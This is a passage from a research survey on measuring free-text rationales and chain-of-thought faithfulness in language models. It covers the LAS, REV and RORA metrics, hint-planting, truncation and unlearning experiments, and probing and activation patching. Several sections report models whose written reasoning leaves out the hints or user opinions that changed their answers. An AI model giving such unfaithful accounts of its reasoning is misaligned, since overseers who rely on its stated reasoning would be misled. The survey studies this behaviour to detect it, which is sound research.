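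All three rationales get the same item score, and LAS distinguishes them only by putting the last one in a different group. REV and RORA rank them as a reader would, but RORA's low score for the synonym depends on the small model flagging "appreciates" as a leak. If the small model misses the word, the evaluator might give "grateful" a probability of 0.80, and the synonym would score 0.69, which is higher than the real reason's score.

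None of the three papers establishes how often this happens. The artificial leaks that Jiang and colleagues tested on ECQA all contain the answer's own words, as in "The answer is Rio de Janeiro." So RORA is well tested on explanations that repeat the answer, but not on those that use a synonym for it.

### Results on ECQA and CoS-E

On the same explanations, Jiang and colleagues compared the measures with each other and with an uncorrected measure of how much a rationale raises accuracy. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

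| Explanation | Uncorrected gain | LAS | REV | RORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECQA explanation | 0.425 | 0.365 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| ECQA explanation plus "The answer is …" | 0.432 | 0.373 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Vacuous rationale | 0.402 | 0.425 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| "The answer is …" and nothing else | 0.432 | 0.506 | −0.010 | 0.025 |
| CoS-E explanation | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.398 |

A rationale that only states the answer gets the highest score on leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), the opposite of what the measure was designed to do. When nearly every rationale leaks the answer, the few that don't still make up half of the score, so the average can be misleading. If every rationale leaks the answer, LAS is undefined.

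REV and RORA both score real explanations well above empty ones. But RORA still gives the vacuous rationale 0.325, which would mean that restating the question and answer made the answer 38% more probable. The CoS-E explanations score only slightly higher, which is consistent with Aggarwal and colleagues' judges' low opinion of them.

The evidence that RORA agrees with people comes from another dataset, StrategyQA. Its yes/no questions require several facts to answer, for example whether the Great Wall of China could connect two American baseball teams. RORA's scores for single rationales correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings, so RORA is better suited to comparing large sets of explanations than to judging one. REV's weak result may also be partly due to the yes/no format, in which a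 vacuous statement gives the answer away almost completely.

*Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) asked people whether the explanations in both datasets contain the background knowledge a question requires. It found that such knowledge helps models even without answer leakage. Including high-quality explanations for 5% of the training data improved performance by 47.22%.

### Whether a true explanation establishes the answer

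None of these measures checks whether a rationale is true. Even a true rationale that supports the answer may not logically prove the answer right.

To say that an explanation "supports" an answer has to mean roughly that the answer follows from the explanation together with everything else people know, because everyday explanations are never complete. For example, "There is food all over the floor, so Alex will mop up" leaves out that Alex wants a clean floor and that mops clean floors, among other things. But if common knowledge already leads to the right answer, then "Alex owns a fridge" supports it equally well, and so does an empty explanation. So for a right answer, there is no clear line between explanations that support it and explanations that don't.

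An explanation that contradicts a right answer, such as "Alex likes food on her floor", is much easier to identify than one that supports it. For a wrong answer, support is easier to identify. "Food tastes better off the floor" clearly supports tasting the food, and it must be false, because a true statement combined with other true knowledge can't lead to a wrong answer. Explanations that rule out a wrong answer are harder to identify, because there may be another reason to choose that answer. "The food is dirty" counts against tasting it, but Alex might be starving.

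One way to test an answer is to assume it and look for a false consequence. If tasting food from the floor were the best thing to do next, that food would have to be good to eat. It isn't, so the answer fails. Finding no false consequence is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed one. Systems that answer multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, since they only have to find the option that an explanation supports most.

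The argument is a reason not to treat support as a yes-or-no matter, but we can still ask whether an explanation makes a difference. The working definition of explanatory inference excludes the fridge because it makes no difference, and REV and RORA exclude it if it doesn't change a model's prediction.

The drawback of that solution is that the score depends on how well the evaluator model can predict the answer without the explanation. A RORA score can't exceed −log P(answer | question). If a strong model gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 from the question alone, even a perfect explanation scores at most 0.02. The average of 1.30 for ECQA was possible only because T5-Base gave the right answers such low probabilities from the questions alone. With a current model as the evaluator, good and empty explanations of easy questions would probably both score close to zero.

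### Newer ratings by people and models

Current models can also rate explanations directly. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo 32B score rationales on 12 qualities, then tested which qualities predict the responses people prefer. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors.

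Informativeness, defined as adding meaningful, relevant details, is the quality closest to the synonymy question. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in this study, higher informativeness scores predicted preference when they came from Gemini or people, but predicted the opposite when they came from GPT-4o or OLMo. The human scores came from the three lead authors, who did not measure how well they agreed. The study covers mathematics and logic and leaves commonsense questions for later work, so it offers limited direct evidence about them.

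Palta and colleagues found that model-written arguments sway both human and model judges of commonsense answers, so replacing human raters with models doesn't remove this source of bias.

An explanation that only restates the model's answer is less useful to an observer who has to predict the model's answers to other questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests explanations this way. In one condition, GPT-4.1 tried to predict how GPT-3.5 would answer related yes/no questions, and could decline to guess. Seeing GPT-3.5's chain of thought raised the share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%, mostly because GPT-4.1 guessed more often, in 76.4% of cases instead of 60.7%. Its accuracy when it did guess rose from 73.3% to 76.8%, which would have raised the share of correct predictions by only about two points at the original rate of guessing.

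### The explanation and the model that wrote it

REV and RORA use only the question, the answer and the rationale as input, so a rationale would get the same score if a person had written it for the model's answer. LAS does use the model's own answers, which a simulator tries to predict. But a rationale written after the answer can help the simulator predict that answer even if the rationale played no part in producing it.

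Chen and colleagues' results show that a rationale can score well without giving a good reason for the answer. They scored chains of thought from the large models GPT-3 and LaMDA on CommonsenseQA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%, but the average REV was 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA. Rationales for right and wrong answers also had similar scores. In another experiment, they added noise to a model's input until it answered the housework question with "backache". Its explanation, that backache is being unable to move "backwards or forwards in a straight line", scored 1.33.

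Training a model to write explanations doesn't reliably remove shortcuts. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) trained six models to answer CommonsenseQA questions and then write ECQA explanations. They tested the models on questions where a word that appears unusually often in right answers, such as "fountain", points to a wrong option. Explanation training generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2. With the full training set, it tended to make the smaller versions and both T5 models more reliant on such words.

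A model that chose "grateful" only because of the word "thankful" would still score highly on REV and RORA if its explanation described Priya's exhaustion and Tom's wish to help. To find out whether the model used its written reasoning, researchers have to change that reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

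## Experiments on whether the stated reasoning produced the answer

A model may write that Priya was up all night and that Tom wanted to help, and then answer "grateful". Researchers call this reasoning post-hoc if the answer was already fixed before the model began writing it. Post-hoc reasoning can read exactly like reasoning that produced the answer, so researchers change the reasoning, the question or the model and measure the effect on the answer.

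### Five interventions

| Intervention | In Priya's story | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after "Priya was up all night" and ask for the answer | The missing text contributed something | The model did not need the missing text |
| Insert a mistake | Write that Tom only wanted to hurry her out of the door | The model uses what the text says | The model ignored the mistake or corrected it |
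| Paraphrase | Give the same reasons in other words | The exact wording mattered | The meaning was enough, or the model did not use the text |
| Plant a hint | Add that a professor thinks the answer is "bored" | The hint had an influence, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it | There is no influence to mention |
| Unlearn a step | Train the model to forget what one step contains, then ask again | The answer depended on that knowledge | The model has another route to the answer |

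Three groups of researchers introduced these methods. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues planted hints in 2023, for example by having a supposed authority suggest an answer. The hints swayed the models, but the models never mentioned the hints in their reasoning.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's stated reasoning by cutting it short, paraphrasing it, or having another model write mistakes into it. They mainly tested a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice sets where they expected reasoning to help. Its answers depended on the stated reasoning much more in some sets than in others, so a result from arithmetic may not hold for everyday questions.

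Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model instead of the text. They trained it to forget one step of its reasoning, then asked the question again without any reasoning. Across four models and four multiple-choice question sets, forgetting a key step often changed the answer. However, the steps that affected the models' answers did not match well with the steps people found plausible, so the sentence a person finds most explanatory may be one the model didn't need.

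The rule counts a whole chain as faithful if forgetting at least one of its steps changes the answer, so a ten-step chain has ten chances to pass.

### Removing the reasoning behind right answers

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on two-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Some questions asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. Others asked whether an action, such as "keeping things clean", is socially appropriate, or whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Logic puzzles served as a comparison.

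For each model and task, researchers drew 50 questions that the model had answered correctly after reasoning. In one condition, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked the model for the answer. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

The table averages the results over the five models.

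| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social appropriateness | 85.8% | 85.6% | 1% | 18% |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 7% | 68% |
| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 24% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles | 68.6% | 78.2% | 6% | 32% |

On the social questions, the models did equally well with and without reasoning, and removing it changed only two of the 250 answers. The models did not need to write out why an action is appropriate to get the answer right.

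In the anachronism experiments, the models rarely needed their own reasoning, but they usually followed a misleading version of it when given one. A researcher who only removed the reasoning would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about whether the models depend on what they write from one who only inserted mistakes. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models reach an answer before writing the reasoning, but that misleading reasoning can still change it.

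The sport figure is less reliable because it depends heavily on one model, Gemma 2 9B, which changed 52% of its answers when dots replaced its reasoning. In a separate test, the model got 22.2% of the sport questions wrong without reasoning and 11.0% wrong with it, so at most 25% (22.2 ÷ 89.0) of the questions it got right with reasoning can have depended on that reasoning. The rest of the 52% probably came from the unusual prompt, in which worked examples with full reasoning precede a set of dots.

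### Counting only right answers

Cox and colleagues chose questions that the models had answered correctly, which suits an inquiry into how right answers arise. But it can also change the result, as Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show. Let C be 1 if the original answer was right and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit to the reasoning. The share of proper changes among right answers, minus the share among all answers, is

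gap = Cov(A, C) ÷ P(C = 1)

In an invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After the edit, its answer changes as it should on 64 of those 80 and on 8 of the other 20. That is 80% of the questions it got right and 72% of all questions. The covariance between getting a question right and changing the answer properly is 0.64 − 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.064, and dividing by 0.80 gives the 8-point gap between the two percentages.

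In their main experiment, Pan and Pan tested GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic tasks and measured a gap of 7.4 points. The gap was also positive for the other three models. It arises partly because easy tasks produce both more right answers and more proper changes, but differences in the number of editable operations accounted for less than half of it.

Pan and Pan could score every case because a program can calculate the new correct answer to an edited sum. Everyday questions seldom have a single correct answer after an edit, so nobody can assume the gap would have the same size, or even the same sign, on those questions.

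### The wrong answer on the last line

Many chains of thought end with a line such as "The answer is 24". If a tester corrupts the end of such a chain, the model may copy the corrupted answer. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect on 300 school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points when that third stated the answer, and by 4 points after Garcia removed the stated answer.

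Garcia also left the steps correct and put a wrong answer on the last line. For models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to zero or close to it. The correct steps had almost no effect once the last line contradicted them.

A commonsense chain could have the same problem. If it gives good reasons why Priya would feel grateful but ends with "The answer is 'bored'", a model that answers "bored" may have just copied the last line.

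Larger models copied less, however. On the mathematics problems, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong last line in 63% to 100% of cases, but a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% and a 32-billion-parameter one in about 1%. These models were reading a finished chain. When Garcia examined models that were still writing, fewer than 5% of the answers were fixed early. A model may therefore copy the answer from a finished chain even if it worked out the answer while writing that chain.

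Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-5 leave out any statement of the answer. Garcia recommends that others at least report how well the model does with the question alone, describe where the answer appears in the chain, and corrupt every part of the chain in turn. The question-only check matters most for commonsense tests. A model that does as well without the chain will give the same answers despite any corruption it can ignore, so unchanged answers don't show how it would use reasoning it needed.

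### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The 2026 paper *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* describes a model that answered "yes" to an everyday ethics question about someone's behaviour, but "no" when the prompt also contained a user's opinion. Its reasoning for "no" did not mention the opinion. After training designed to make its reasoning more faithful, the model gave its reasons for "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no". Only the reasoning written after training would let a reader predict how the model answers when the prompt contains no opinion.

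Results like the earlier one support the view that readers should not rely on stated reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues want researchers to verify its faithfulness by other methods before drawing conclusions from it, but would still use it for communication and monitoring.

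Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithfulness, because a short text has to leave out most of the many influences on a model's computation. They first repeated the usual hint test with three small models on StrategyQA and two sets of school science questions, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA, the second of which also calls for commonsense knowledge. The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, or black squares that marked the answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention it at least 80% of the time in every combination.

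They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many combinations, and replacing it with black squares changed the answer in 60% of cases for Llama 3.2 3B. The unlearning test often gave even stronger evidence that the stated reasoning had produced the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains the test could assess contained a step whose removal from the model's knowledge changed the answer.

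Next, they generated 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. If n responses follow the hint and c of them mention it, that chance is

1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, extra responses hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many of the explanations are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

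That reading of the 0.9 is generous. If every question had the same rate of mentions, a 13% chance of mentioning the professor in each response would be enough to produce it across 16 responses, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. A user normally sees one response, which at that rate would leave the professor out 87% of the time.

### Influence through the text

Their best evidence comes from swapping the reasoning between two versions of a question. Call the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint the plain reasoning, and the reasoning it wrote with the hint, but without mentioning it, the swayed reasoning. Two differences separate the routes by which the hint can act:

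direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, plain reasoning) − P(hinted answer | question, plain reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | question, swayed reasoning) − P(hinted answer | question, plain reasoning)

Suppose the professor's hint is "bored". If the model gives "bored" a probability of 0.05 after Priya's story and the plain reasoning, and 0.30 after the same story and the swayed reasoning, the indirect effect is 0.25. The hint is no longer in the prompt, so it can only have affected the answer through the reasoning text.

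With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three test sets, so the reasoning did affect the answers even though it left out the hint. But someone reading the reasoning swayed by the hint would not learn why the model began to argue for "bored". Whether that reasoning counts as faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. It is a partly correct account of which arguments led to the answer, but it would mislead someone checking for improper influences.

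For commonsense questions, the suspected influence is usually a word that belongs to the story, such as "thankful" in Priya's. The hint test would work well here. Researchers could add "thankful" to stories where it changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete. Swapping the reasoning would show whether the reasons the model did write had a separate effect on the answer.

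### Who decides what counts as a mention

A hint test also needs a person or program to judge whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, between 39.7% and 89.9% of responses acknowledged it, depending on the model. The questions come from university subjects and graduate science, so the rates don't carry over to everyday questions.

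Faithfulness rates also depend on how the reasoning is scored. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer. A keyword search classified 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding language models as judges raised this to 82.6%, while Claude Sonnet, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint, classified only 69.7% as faithful. For one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two of the classifiers differed by 30.6 points. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, even when the studies used the same hints.

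Zaman and Srivastava's own judge was unreliable at detecting mentions of the hint. It agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, since the true number of mentions would be 0.36 ÷ 0.31, or about 1.16 times the reported number. The overall rate of omission may therefore be roughly right, even though the judge often misidentified which chains mentioned the hint. Those mistakes could have distorted the follow-up tests, which used only chains without a reported mention, so the researchers repeated the dots and unlearning tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words. Their findings held.

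Tests that don't need such a judge can also disagree. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models to do better on one faithfulness test at a time and checked whether their scores on the others rose. On OpenBookQA, training for one way of corrupting the text improved the score for another in 45 of 72 comparisons, compared with about 36 expected by chance. Training for the unlearning test carried over more often, in 24 of 30 comparisons. A claim that a model's reasoning is faithful should therefore include the test used.

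### When writing the reason out changes the result

Reasoning helps more on some commonsense questions than Cox and colleagues' results on social questions suggest. In *Large Decision Models* (October 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had the same model choose an option either immediately or after reasoning step by step. On WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style questions, reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points for Gemma-4-31B and by 22 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

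The researchers attribute the gain to making implicit commonsense explicit. In one of their examples, the reasoning includes "cereal is eaten, a shake is drunk".

A gain of 22 points means that the model answered at least 22% of the questions correctly only when it could reason. This is much stronger evidence that the reasoning mattered than a plausible explanation alone. It doesn't prove that the stated facts made the difference, because writing hundreds of words also gives a model more computation before it answers. A follow-up experiment could keep the reasoning the same length but replace the useful fact with a false one, such as that people drink cereal.

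Reasoning also spoiled some right answers. The table shows Gemma's results for three kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Questions | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Corrected | Spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates and amounts | 161 | 61.5% | 100.0% | 62 | 0 |
| Commonsense and pronouns | 500 | 80.0% | 86.0% | 43 | 13 |
| Whether one text supports another | 954 | 80.8% | 76.7% | 29 | 68 |

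Many of the losses in the last row came from the model reading too literally. People accept that someone who "seemed tongue-tied" couldn't speak, and the model's quick answer was closer to this view than its answer after reasoning, which treated the inference as uncertain.

Whether the stated reasoning produces the answer also depends on how the model was trained. On soft-reasoning tasks such as commonsense questions, the 2025 study *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* found that ordinary instruction-tuned models often used reasoning to justify an answer they already favoured. Models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning depended heavily on their own reasoning and frequently changed their answers after it. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning fell in between. Cox and colleagues tested five models, all instruction-tuned, so the low rates of change they found may not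 apply to current reasoning models.

### Why easy questions are the hardest case

Gemma answered 430 of the 500 commonsense questions correctly after reasoning, and it had answered 387 (90%) of those correctly without reasoning. Removing the reasoning would therefore leave most of these answers unchanged, whether the explanation was good or bad.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used harder questions from mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate science, and left out every question that the model got right without reasoning. The same rule would discard 400 of the 500 commonsense questions. The researchers cut chains of thought after every sentence and found that the model usually settled on its final answer at a single sentence, often well before the end. In one test on competition mathematics, they changed 20% of the numbers in the text. The answer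 stayed the same 95% of the time if the changes came after that sentence, but only 61% of the time if they came up to and including it.

The results of inserting a mistake into the reasoning are no easier to interpret. If the reasoning says that Tom only wanted to hurry Priya out of the door, but the story shows that he wanted to help, a good assistant should ignore the mistake and still answer "grateful". Cox and colleagues point out that this is arguably the better behaviour but still counts as unfaithful. *RFEval* (2026) also classes such silent corrections as unfaithful, because the right answer doesn't follow from the reasoning before it.

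An explanation may accurately describe how the model chose its answer even if the model didn't need to write it out. While reading the story, the model may have inferred that Tom wanted to help, chosen "grateful" for that reason, and then written the inference as its explanation. Deleting the explanation would not change the answer, because the model had already made the inference. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* describes the opposite case, in which the written reasoning influences the answer but inaccurately describes how the model decided.

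An unchanged answer is therefore not a sign that the explanation is false, because a confident model can correctly describe its grounds for an answer it would have given without the explanation. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without reasoning agree mostly on questions where the model has a strong belief from the start. Unfaithful explanations were more common where its beliefs were weak.

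For easy questions, comparing a minimal pair of stories is often more informative than editing the model's written reasoning. If the model switches to "resentful" when Tom only wants to hurry Priya out, his motive affects its answer, whether or not the model needs to write it down. A chain of thought that names the motive in both versions is then plausibly accurate. If the model still answers "grateful" in the changed story and cites Tom's kindness, its answer doesn't depend on the reason it gave.

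Even this does not show whether the model used the motive in the way it describes. The unlearning test comes closer, since it can detect knowledge the model relies on even if the model does not write it out. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed concepts inside the model that were active both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. They found that concepts with a strong effect on the answer do not always appear in the written reasoning.

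## Evidence from inside the model

A model that answers "drive" to the car wash question without writing any reasoning may still have worked out that the car has to be at the car wash. To show this, researchers need evidence that the model represents this requirement before it answers, and that changing the representation changes the answer. Such evidence matters more as models rely less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

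Direct evidence on commonsense questions is still thin, and much of what follows comes from other tasks.

### Probes, patches and circuits

Inside a language model, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's, and blocks called MLPs add information to each state separately.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect information in these states. To look for a requirement like the one in the car wash question, they would collect states from questions with and without such a requirement and train the probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new questions, the states contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but the model may not use it. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) notes this problem in *Before the Word*, along with a partial remedy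 called a control task, which tests how much of the probe's success comes from its own ability to learn.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. They can repeat this in many places to look for a circuit, a small set of parts that together produce a behaviour. This requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study open-weight models.

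### A patching experiment on the car wash pair

This is a hypothetical experiment with invented results. One prompt begins "I want to wash my car at the car wash" and the other "I want to buy a gift card at the car wash". Both then give the distance and ask whether to walk or drive.

1. Run both prompts and check that the model prefers driving for the first and walking for the second.
2. Save the hidden state at the end of the gift card prompt's first sentence, in a middle layer.
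3. Run the first prompt again, overwrite the state at the same place with the saved one, and let the model continue.
4. Measure the change in s, the score from the distance sweeps (the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive").

Suppose s rises from −2 to +1. Before the change, driving was about 7.4 times as probable as walking (e²); afterward, walking is about 2.7 times as probable as driving. The model processes the prompt from left to right, so the saved state cannot contain a choice between options that appear later. What the model stored about the errand must have affected the answer.

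But the saved state also contains information about the gift card, and the model may simply associate gift cards with walking. To test this, researchers could train a probe on other errands and change only the part of the state that the probe uses to detect a requirement. If the answer still switched, an association with gift cards would be an unlikely explanation.

### Copying in a stated requirement

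Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, ran a related experiment on the CORE-100 scenarios with two open-weight models. Their probe used the state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the requirement applied. For the patch, they took the last-token state from a prompt that stated the requirement and copied it into the model's run on the ordinary prompt, where the model has to infer the requirement.

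In the table, preference is the log of how many times as probable the right action is as the wrong one.

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the requirement applies | 76.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy when the prompt states it | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| Best accuracy of the probe | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Preference before the patch | 1.40 | 0.49 |
| Preference after the patch | 7.78 | 0.42 |

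The patch raised Qwen3-14B's odds of choosing the right action from about 4:1 to about 2,400:1, but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The strength of the probe's signal also correlated only weakly with the models' preferences (0.13 and 0.22). Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that models encode the requirement but often fail to use it in the decision. Earlier behavioural results are consistent with that conclusion. When Li and colleagues hid or contradicted the distance to the car wash, all seven models moved towards driving, while changes to the stated goal, which implies the requirement, had smaller and inconsistent effects.

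"Know" may be too strong a word, because the probe separates prompts that differ in wording, and for GPT-OSS-20B it was already 87.5% accurate at layer 4. The researchers kept all versions of a scenario together when they split the data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising "couch" and "lamp". It could still have learned phrasing shared by many of the versions without a requirement.

The patch has a different limitation. It supplies a requirement that the model has read, so it shows that Qwen3-14B can use this information once its state contains it, but not that the model's ordinary correct answers come from inferring the requirement.

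The last token is also where the model is about to answer, so the patch may have copied a decision along with the requirement. But the same patch changed Qwen3-14B's preference by only 0.84 in the versions without a requirement, where a copied "drive" should also have had a large effect. Using donor states from unrelated scenarios would be a useful further check, but the paper mentions such a control without giving results.

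The paper does not count how many wrong answers the patch corrected. Qwen3-14B already preferred the right action on average, so some of the large shift may have only made it more certain of answers that were already right. The failure with GPT-OSS-20B is also inconclusive, because the researchers patched one layer at one position and acknowledge that a wider patch might work. They suggest that seven other models share the same internal pattern, but they probed only two. A table elsewhere in the paper implies an impossible accuracy of −0.02, so an independent replication would be useful.

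### Swapping states between Winograd twins

An older experiment comes closer to the design above. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) swapped hidden states between paired sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available". They masked the pronoun and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Paul" and "George" in its place.

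They measured the effect of a swap as

effect = [P(right name) ÷ P(wrong name) before the swap] ÷ [the same ratio after the swap]

Suppose the model gives Paul a probability of 0.6 and George 0.2 before the swap, a ratio of 3. If the swap changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.5, so the effect is 3 divided by 0.5, or 6.

The main analysis used the largest version of ALBERT, which got both twins right in 63 of 200 pairs. In its early layers, swapping the state of the changed word ("successful" or "available") switched the answer, as expected. In later layers that effect faded, and swaps elsewhere in the sentence, including at the two names, began to affect the answer. In one example, swaps at "tried to call" and at the comma also had an effect. Of the model's 64 attention heads, 23 had a significant effect somewhere.

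Yamakoshi and colleagues compared this with sentences in which grammar determines the answer, such as those where "weren't" can only go with "they". In those sentences, information passed more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun. The researchers suggest that in the Winograd sentences, the model combines the changed word with the rest of the situation before selecting a name.

When the two sentences differed only by a synonym ("accessible" and "available"), swaps had no significant effect, so changing a word is not enough to produce the effect. But like the synonym swap in Priya's story, this test cannot rule out word association.

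The researchers raise this possibility and checked whether the changed word was closer in meaning to the right name or noun than to the wrong one, using the numbers that represent each word before the model's first layer. This rule solved only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs. Simple similarity therefore explains few of the right answers, though an association with a whole phrase such as "tried to call" could explain more.

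### Shortcuts and hidden steps in other tasks

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They planted a shortcut in the training data by always pairing one actor's name with a positive label and another's with a negative one. Even though the names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews, accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% to 54.3% when the text contained the name paired with negative labels.

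Patching showed that the first MLP block added information about the actor at the name, and that a few attention heads in the last layers carried this information to the position where the model gives its label. Eshuijs and colleagues then gave the model reviews with a neutral name and patched in only this circuit's activity from reviews that named the "bad" actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews contained that actor's name. The circuit reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones. Switching off these attention heads greatly reduced the shortcut's effect and did little harm to the rest of the classification.

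The same method might work for Priya's story. Researchers could look for heads that carry information from "thankful" to "grateful", switch them off, and see whether the model still answers correctly. This would probably be harder than with a planted name, which has one artificial effect, because the model also uses the meaning of "thankful" in many other ways.

Two-step factual questions allow a more direct study of the intermediate step. A model asked for the mother of a song's singer might recall the singer first, or it might have learned to associate the song's title with the mother's name. If researchers replace the model's internal representation of the singer with that of another singer, a model that takes both steps should name the other singer's mother, while a model that relies on the direct association should give the same answer as before. Li, Krishnan and Padman cite a 2024 study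 by Yang and colleagues as evidence that models represent such unstated steps. Commonsense questions are harder to test this way because an intermediate step such as "the car has to be there" has no single name to look for.

A model may also use one value in an inference and output another. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models with about 3 billion parameters simple sentences about coloured objects. One task also included a rule that assigned objects to recipients by colour. They could change the inferred recipient independently of the reported colour.

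### How far to trust a circuit

Patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates the share of terms missed in an idealised case where the output is a cubic function of the patched places. With two places, x and y, such a function has ten terms, and single patches cannot detect the three that contain both (xy, x²y and xy²), which is 30.0% of the total. With five places, the share is 71.4%.

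A circuit can also turn out to serve tasks other than the one it was extracted for. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, from five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, different examples of the same task used largely the same parts. But disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the circuits of other tasks. With a second extraction method, the difference was 5.4 points.

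Circuits built from single neurons were more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the other examples' circuits. The two extraction methods also produced different circuits for the same task, which shared 23% of their parts, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

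Attention heads that matter for Winograd sentences therefore don't necessarily form a commonsense circuit. Yamakoshi and colleagues compared Winograd sentences with sentences that contain grammatical cues, and found that some of the same heads matter for both, but in different layers.

### Turning internal activity into words

Researchers at the leading companies have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, and Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic a year later. Explaining a model's mechanisms in full has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

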